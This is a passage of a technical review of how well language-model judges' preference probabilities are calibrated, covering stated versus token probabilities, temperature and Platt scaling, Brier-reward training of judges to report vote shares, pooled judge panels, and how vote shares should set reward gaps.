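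The average error across the five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Unlike ECE, these averages weight every bin equally. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by bin size would probably raise their average error. The middle bins hold few pairs, so their odd win rates may be noise.

"A won" in this table probably means that GPT-5 gave A a higher score, not that people preferred it. Landesberg's reference scores came with an existing dataset. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appear to be the same five sets of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, and its reference scores come from GPT-5. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports the same source for a public sample from that project. The table therefore probably measures calibration to another model's scores,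 and calibration to human preferences could be better or worse.

It is less clear which judge produced the probabilities. Landesberg doesn't name one for this test, but names GPT-5 as the judge in the main experiments. If GPT-5 also produced the reference scores, however, it is strange that the judge's scores correlated with them at only 0.47 in those experiments, when on a smaller sample GPT-5.2 reached 0.87 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.56. Landesberg also gives the judge's temperature as 0, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that this setting was unavailable for GPT-5. The judge run at temperature 0 in that project was the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

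One possible explanation is that some scores attributed to GPT-5 came from GPT-4.1-nano. In a separate test against GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the 0.47 and 0.27 reported for the main judge. If the scores were misattributed, the weak link between scores and quality gaps in the main experiment came from a small model. We still wouldn't know which model judged the 490 pairs, so the table is safer to use as an example of severe miscalibration than as a measurement of GPT-5.

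### Token probabilities, sampled verdicts and stated probabilities

Badshah and colleagues compared several ways of getting a confidence from the same judge. These are their results on MT-Bench.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen2.5 7B, ECE | Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC | Qwen2.5 14B, ECE | Qwen2.5 14B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.239 | 0.658 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Token probability, both orders averaged | 0.143 | 0.685 | 0.174 | 0.777 |
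| Agreement between verdicts in the two orders | 0.193 | 0.656 | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Majority share of five sampled verdicts | 0.241 | 0.413 | 0.212 | 0.464 |
| Majority share of five simulated annotators | 0.174 | 0.594 | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Stated confidence | 0.146 | 0.497 | 0.114 | 0.450 |

The stated confidence has a fairly low ECE and an AUROC near 0.5, a combination that a constant would also produce. A judge that always states 0.88 has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE equal to the difference between 0.88 and its accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B's results are close to this on all three benchmarks, where its accuracy and ECE add up to 0.877, 0.885 and 0.880. The confidence it usually states may simply be closer to its accuracy than its token probabilities are.

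The pattern is even clearer for Skywork-Critic, an 8B model trained specifically to compare responses. On all three benchmarks, the AUROC of its stated confidence was exactly 0.500, and its ECE was within 0.001 of its accuracy minus 0.5. A confidence of 0.5 on every pair would produce these results. The judge may have written no number, leaving the software to fill one in. Its token probabilities did separate correct judgments from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.706 on MT-Bench.

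The prompt's wording is another problem. Badshah and colleagues asked for a score from 0.0 for a "total guess" to 1.0 for "absolute certainty". A judge that followed this instruction would report 0.0 for a total guess between two responses, even though such a guess is right half the time, so it would look underconfident when the score is read as a probability. Stated confidence also doesn't always have the lower ECE. For Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench, its ECE was 0.213, compared with 0.107 for token probabilities.

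In Landesberg's test, the stated probabilities were informative. The favoured response won 88% of the time when the probability was below 0.2 and 76% when it was above 0.8, compared with 59% and 46% in the two bins closer to the middle. Landesberg used different judges from Badshah and colleagues, and asked them for the probability that A is better, which requires weighing the two responses, whereas Badshah and colleagues asked for a confidence alongside a verdict. The wording could explain why the results differed, but neither study varied it while keeping the judge and the data fixed. A developer who wants to use stated probabilities as labels would need to check both the ECE and the AUROC for their judge and prompt.

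If a judge answers immediately, sampling its verdicts should add little to reading the token probability directly, because sampling at a temperature of 1 only approximates that probability. Badshah and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes extreme probabilities more extreme, turning 0.97 into 0.993, for example. At that probability, five samples would nearly always agree, even if the verdict was wrong.

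Their sampling test does not appear to have been a like-for-like comparison. For Qwen2.5 7B, the majority vote of the five samples agreed with people on 84.3% of MT-Bench pairs, against 73.1% for the most likely token. If the judge answers immediately, the majority of many samples is the most likely token, so voting can't explain an 11-point gain. The samples may have included reasoning, or the prompt or pairs may have differed. The poor AUROC is therefore weak evidence against sampled verdicts in general.

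Simulated annotators add more useful variation because the prompt changes between answers. The judge answers five times, each time after seeing a different set of five example judgements, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree with the majority. Disagreement therefore reflects how much the verdict depends on the examples. This method gave a lower ECE than a single-order token probability for both judges, but it was worse at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones and took five queries instead of one. Averaging token probabilities over the two orders did better on both measures with two queries.

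### Reasoning before the verdict

The token probabilities so far came from judges that had to answer without reasoning first. When a judge does reason first, its final probability is usually close to 0 or 1, as both Bai and colleagues and *Cherry-pick Override* found. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning can collapse the spread of a judge's distribution over verdicts, often making its judgements worse. Losing that spread removes useful information, because the mean of the distribution was generally a better judgement than its most likely value.

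ECE can fail to detect this loss. If every final probability is 1, the ECE equals the judge's error rate. A reasoning judge that is right 95% of the time would have an ECE of 0.05, lower than any value Badshah and colleagues report for the four judges above, even though its soft labels would be the same as hard ones. If reasoning makes a judge more accurate, its ECE can improve while its labels lose all gradation. AUROC would detect the problem, because equal probabilities can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

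Landesberg tested whether thinking step by step before scoring improves a judge's estimate of its own uncertainty, using 300 prompts with several responses each. With step-by-step thinking, the judge used 287 tokens instead of 6 and picked the best response 35% of the time instead of 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. The margin between its top scores was still unrelated to how much a better choice would have gained.

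Asking for a score and a 95% confidence interval took only 21 tokens, and the width of the interval correlated weakly with that gain (0.10). The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time in a related test on 500 prompts.

When Landesberg averaged five judge scores for each response, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. These experiments used scores for individual responses, so they don't establish how well calibrated a reasoning judge's pairwise verdicts would be if a developer averaged several runs.

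### Calibration and strength of preference

Even a perfectly calibrated judge might not measure how much better one response is than the other. Calibration tests compare a probability with a winner, and the winner is the same whether it is slightly better or far better. If every quality gap in a dataset became ten times as large without changing any winners or any of the judge's probabilities, the judge's ECE, Brier score and AUROC would stay the same.

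Calibration can conflict with reading a probability as the strength of a preference. In the public sample that Sood analysed, GPT-5 scored an ordinary response above a deliberately unhelpful one on all 20 prompts, by an average of 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1. A calibrated judge that recognised such pairs would give the ordinary response a probability near 1. If the reference labels always favoured a clean text over a copy with one typo, the judge should give the clean text nearly the same probability, even though the difference in quality is much smaller.

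Sood's analysis also shows how a poor measure of quality can yield usable probabilities. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61.0% of 480 responses a score of 0.85, and its scores correlated moderately with GPT-5's, at 0.390. But when it scored two responses differently, GPT-5 gave the same one the higher score 73.6% of the time. Sood fitted a logistic curve that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, so that a difference of 0.10 becomes a probability of about 0.60. Such a curve can give well-calibrated probabilities even if the score differences poorly measure how much better one response is than the other.

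Sood concludes that judges are better at comparing responses than at measuring them. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Most of the comparisons pair responses to different prompts, so the judge could do well by relying on which prompts tend to get good answers. On 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, the judge tied on 23 and was right on 22 of the other 26. However, 18 of those 26 involved the deliberately unhelpful responses, and the judge was right on four of the remaining eight.

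Landesberg's larger experiment, on 5,000 prompts, measured the chance of a mistake separately from the size of the resulting loss. A wider margin between the judge's top scores went with slightly more correct choices (a correlation of 0.063), but also with a slightly larger loss when the judge was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled, leaving a correlation of -0.033 between the margin and what a perfect choice would have gained. Even where confidence helps predict whether the judge is right, it may be almost useless for predicting how much a perfect choice would gain.

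## Recalibrating judges and training them to report vote shares

Many post-trained judges give probabilities that are too extreme. A developer with some human-labelled pairs can correct this afterwards by rescaling the judge's log-odds. A more ambitious option is to train the judge to report the fraction of people who would prefer a response.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant T:

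p' = σ(log(p / (1 - p)) / T)

A label of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.9. Dividing by T = 3 gives 1.3, or a probability of 0.79. This is the same operation as raising the temperature in the softmax, except that the developer chooses T to fit observed outcomes. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the usual procedure, which is to pick the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on a labelled validation set. The negative log-likelihood is the average of -log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If a judge always assigned its favoured response a probability of 0.97 and was right 73% of the time, the best T would be about 3.5.

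Among the corrections that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) tried on neural networks, temperature scaling was the simplest and often the most effective. Platt scaling is slightly more flexible because it also adds a shift b:

p' = σ(a × log(p / (1 - p)) + b)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. In that case, a = 1/T. The table shows both methods applied to four labels.

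| Original label | Target gap | Temperature scaling, T = 3 | New gap | Platt scaling, a = 1/3, b = 0.2 | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | -0.41 | 0.47 | -0.14 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.50 |

Temperature scaling never changes which response wins, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change their sign. Platt scaling can reverse a close verdict if b isn't zero, as in the first row. But b should be zero for a pairwise judge whose labels average both orders. The names A and B are arbitrary, so swapping them should turn p' into 1 - p', which happens only if b = 0. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling and keeps every winner. If the judge gets each pair in only one order, b can correct for its average position bias, and the correction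 is meant to reverse some close verdicts.

Temperature scaling divides every target reward gap by T without changing which response wins. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, T = 3 has the same effect on reinforcement learning as tripling the penalty strength β, so a developer who already tunes β may gain little from temperature scaling. The scale matters more when the reward model is also trained on labels from another source. In Constitutional AI, for example, crowdworkers labelled helpfulness and an AI labelled harmlessness, so the size of the reward gaps implied by the AI's labels partly determined how much harmlessness counted relative to helpfulness.

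### A reward that is highest at the true vote share

Rescaling can't make a judge better at telling close pairs from lopsided ones. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write down the probability that response B is better. Because the judge writes the probability out, it can reason first without pushing the number to 0 or 1.

Their main method is reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. Each pair has a single vote y, which is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. If the judge writes p, it earns

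1 - (p - y)²

and if it writes no readable number, it earns 0. Suppose a fraction s of annotators prefers B. The expected reward for writing p is then

1 - s(1 - p)² - (1 - s)p² = 1 - s(1 - s) - (p - s)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = s. If 70% of annotators prefer B, a judge that writes 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for writing 0.5 and 0.70 for writing 1. The judge therefore does best by reporting the vote share, even though every vote is 0 or 1. A reward for picking the right winner would instead have favored reporting certainty.

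The reward also discourages a judge from giving different numbers on different runs. Alternating between 0.6 and 0.8 when the share is 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.01 on average. However, Li and colleagues' proof describes an ideal judge that can represent the right number for every pair, and it omits the penalty they used in training for drifting from the original model.

Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, the log of the probability that the judge gave to the annotator's choice. It has the same optimum as the Brier reward, apart from a limit that keeps probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, but its penalty for a confident mistake can reach 6.9 instead of 1. They found that the Brier reward worked better for both judges, and suspect that the logarithmic reward's heavy penalties made training unstable.

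### The votes behind the vote shares

The "population" in this experiment was one language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which cast each training vote under a randomly drawn persona: a technical specialist, a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator, a champion of concision, a seeker of nuance, a creative critic or an everyday user. The everyday user accounted for 40% of the votes and each of the others for 10%. A vote share here is therefore how often Gemini would prefer a response across these seven personas, and people might divide quite differently.

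Li and colleagues compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a judge. For reinforcement learning, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts, each with a pair of responses. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to write the vote share as text. They tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. In the table, squared error compares the judge's probability with the vote share, while agreement and ECE use the majority label.

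| Method | Gemma squared error | Gemma agreement | Gemma ECE | Qwen squared error | Qwen agreement | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

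Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, achieved about four fifths of the trained judge's reduction in squared error on Gemma and about two thirds on Qwen. It also had a lower ECE on Gemma, 0.083 against 0.088. That comparison is slightly unfair to the trained judge, because ECE here measures calibration to the majority label, which makes correct vote shares look underconfident. Squared error against the vote share fits the training goal better, and the trained judge had the lower squared error on both models.

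Two other corrections are meant to remove the judge's lean towards one answer without changing the scale of its probabilities. Batch calibration, which estimates the lean from the judge's average probability over the test set, hardly changed the squared error. Contextual calibration, which estimates it from a prompt with the content replaced by something like "N/A", helped Qwen but raised Gemma's squared error from 0.116 to 0.138. The error that a simple correction could fix therefore came mostly from the scale of the probabilities rather than from an overall lean.

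The trained judges still made sizable errors in the vote share, typically about 0.28 (a squared error of 0.076). Noise in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, which leaves a typical error of at least 0.23. For a pair that really divides people 60-40, an error of that size could produce a label of 0.37 or 0.83.

Reinforcement learning on single votes beat supervised fine-tuning on ten-vote shares, but the two differ in both training method and data. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The resulting judge beat the untrained one but did worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single votes, so more varied prompts helped more than cleaner labels. This fits the earlier result that single votes give the right gradient on average. The training method may matter too, since supervised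 fine-tuning rewards only the exact target text. If the target is 0.7, a judge that puts its remaining probability on "0.6" scores no better than one that puts it on "0.1".

### Position consistency and human labels

The trained judges' choices depended much less on the order of the responses. Qwen picked the same winner in both orders on 65.3% of pairs when Li and colleagues read its token probabilities, and on 90.1% after training with the Brier reward. For Gemma, the figure rose from 79.6% to 89.3%. The average change in a response's probability when the response switched position fell from 0.339 to 0.096 for Qwen and from 0.191 to 0.103 for Gemma.

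Temperature scaling also reduced these changes, to 0.195 and 0.124, but only by moving all the probabilities towards 0.5, and it barely affected how often the winner flipped. The training data contained each pair in both orders, which probably taught the judges some consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised judges were also trained on swapped copies and reached only about 83%. The baselines don't include order averaging, so it is unclear how the trained judges compare with an ordinary judge queried once in each order.

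The human labels come mainly from PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 pairs, each labeled by three annotators. The judges trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of pairs for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues don't report PandaLM results for the same two judges before training, so it is unknown how training changed their agreement with humans. The test also scores only the choice of winner, so a judge could score well with badly calibrated probabilities.

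A smaller test compared the judge's predictions with human votes. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43.4% of comparisons. Predictions from six versions of the Qwen judge ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%, and the closest was 36.6%. Li and colleagues report that the trained versions came closer than the untrained ones. But this is a single share for the whole dataset, which a judge could match while misjudging every pair. It remains untested whether training on Gemini's votes produces calibrated estimates of how people divide on a particular pair.

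### Calibrating a panel of judges

A developer can also pool many judges and recalibrate the combined probability. Li (2026) asks in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* whether it is better to keep the whole panel or only its most accurate members.

The method gives each judge's vote a weight of log(a / (1 - a)), where a is the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets -0.85, so its vote counts just as strongly for the opposite response. If two 70% judges vote for A and a 30% judge votes for B, all three votes count toward A, giving log-odds of 2.54, or a probability of 0.93.

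This calculation assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. If the second 70% judge is a copy of the first, the right answer is 0.84. Real panels contain many related models, so the combined probabilities tend to be far too confident. On JudgeBench, the negative log-likelihood was 1.224 for all 38 judges and 0.589 for the best five. The full panel did worse than always answering 0.5, which would score 0.693.

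Li then recalibrates the combined probability, mainly with beta calibration, which extends Platt scaling by letting high and low probabilities have different slopes. This reversed the comparison, with all 38 judges together reaching a loss of 0.016 and the best five 0.019. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 reward models reached 0.006 and the best five 0.013. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since an ideal forecaster can ignore a useless judge and so can't do worse with more information.

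But these losses are suspiciously low. Recalibration raised accuracy on JudgeBench from about 74% to almost 100%, although it only converts one combined score into another. If the labels were divided evenly between the two responses, this could happen only if the original scores already separated the two labels almost perfectly, but at the wrong cutoff. A more likely explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value, for example because Li recorded each vote as "correct" or "incorrect" instead of as A or B. The recalibrated panel could then reach almost 100% by always predicting "correct".

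Another result suggests the same problem. Several very flexible calibrators reached a loss of 0.001 on every benchmark, the lowest value that the limits on the probabilities allow. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting should raise the loss on separate evaluation pairs, not minimize it. Until someone repeats the experiment with balanced labels, the case for keeping weak judges rests mostly on the theory. This problem doesn't affect the uncorrected panel's overconfidence.

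### Reinforcement learning on a recalibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor train a language model on recalibrated probabilities, which none of the experiments above involved. Their preprint is about a judge that their own company makes. The judge estimates whether a single answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so the results concern correctness rather than preference.

Their judge adds a trained output layer to a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters and gives probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. They average these probabilities over both orders of the options, apply Platt scaling fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and use the result as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. This model writes eight answers to each problem, and the algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

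For comparison, they trained another copy on token probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and averaging and a separate Platt fit to the same labels. On the answers that the small models wrote during training, the new judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the token probabilities. Both judges used Platt scaling, so the difference comes from the added output layer and its training, and does not measure how much Platt scaling helped.

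The better-calibrated reward did not clearly produce a better model.

| Reward | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 75.5% |
| New judge, recalibrated | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge's lead over token probabilities is 1.3 points (95% interval -0.5 to 3.1), and each figure comes from one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor consider their hypothesis about a better policy only partly supported. One reason is that 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong, so a reward for correctness gave almost no useful signal within those groups. The algorithm also subtracts each group's average reward, which cancels any error that all eight answers share. ECE can therefore halve without much effect on training. They didn't train a model on raw token probabilities, so they haven't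 measured the benefit of recalibration itself.

Calibration also depended on problem difficulty. On the full training set, the new judge's average probability was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, it averaged 0.28, although only 17% of answers were correct. The Platt fit may explain both errors, because its shift of -0.56 was fitted to labelled data in which 36% of answers were correct. That shift makes the probabilities too low when the model is right more often than that and too high when it is right less often. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred hard answers.

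A shuffled set of preference pairs avoids this problem, because A wins half the time however hard the pairs are. But the slope can still be wrong. If a judge stays just as confident on harder pairs, as several judges seemed to on harder benchmarks, it needs a higher T there. More generally, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that a correction carries over only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new data as on the calibration data. Differences in length, style or type of prompt can violate this condition.

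When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the recalibration fitted on mathematics to four other domains, the ECE of the token probabilities rose in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following, while the new judge's ECE fell in all four. The new judge's advantage was much smaller on RewardBench 2, which consists of preference comparisons. Its Brier score was 0.214, compared with 0.215 for token probabilities, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs did better than both, at 0.153. The results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a similar judge would supply better preference labels.

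### Whose votes to count

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that where people systematically disagree, the calibration target may have to be a distribution over their judgements. Unlike calibrating a judge to correct answers, calibrating it to vote shares requires choosing whose judgements to include.

The weights on Li and colleagues' personas show how much this can matter. Suppose the everyday user and the champion of concision prefer a short response A, while the other five personas prefer a detailed response B. A gets 50% of the votes because the everyday user has four times the weight of each of the others. With equal weights, A would get 29%. The target reward gap is 0 with the original weights and -0.92 with equal weights, and a judge could be perfectly calibrated to either target.

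The best argument for a broad population is that the finished model will serve many kinds of people, and a developer who counts only selected annotators imposes those annotators' tastes on everyone else. With a broad sample, the developer also doesn't have to decide who is an expert. But votes reflect beliefs as well as tastes. Li and colleagues cite psychology research that traces disagreement partly to the different weights people put on the same considerations and partly to different beliefs about the evidence. If those beliefs are wrong, a judge calibrated to the votes will reward the mistake.

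It seems reasonable to ask a broad group about tone or length and to ask specialists about facts. Many responses differ in both style and accuracy, though, and a single vote doesn't show which difference decided it. A developer could collect separate votes on accuracy and style, but would still have to choose how much weight to give each.

### Whether a 60-40 split should mean a small reward gap

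Suppose people's preferences are settled and 60% prefer A. The training loss turns this into a gap of 0.41, compared with 2.94 for a 95-5 split. The case for the small gap is that the minority's votes should count for something, and that a narrow majority shouldn't outweigh other reasons to prefer B. A small gap also guards against sampling noise. If people are divided 50-50, a sample of ten will give A six or more votes 38% of the time, and a large gap would turn that chance result into a firm preference.

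The opposing argument is that even a narrow majority justifies a firm preference, because a model often has to give one response without knowing who is asking. If 60% of people prefer A, always giving A satisfies more people than any mixture of the two responses would. The usual objection is that the same people may be in the minority on question after question, and a model that always sides with the majority would never give them the response they prefer.

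Neither argument works for every 60-40 split. If 60% of readers recognise the correct answer to a sum and 40% don't, the gap should be large. If 60% slightly prefer a joke that the other 40% find degrading, a developer might reasonably want the gap to favour the response without the joke. The vote share is the same in both cases, so better calibration can't determine what the gap should be.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a balanced model either. If the original model is equally likely to write A or B, a gap of 0.41 produces a 60-40 split only when the penalty strength β is 1. At β = 0.1, the trained model writes A almost every time. A developer who wants the trained model to still reflect the minority's preferences therefore has to account for this effect when choosing β, or train the model to respond differently to different groups.

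It helps to separate the judge's estimate from the developer's choice of gap. If a judge reports that 60% of people prefer A, the developer can choose a gap of 0.41 for a question of style and a much larger gap when a fact-check has found an error in B.
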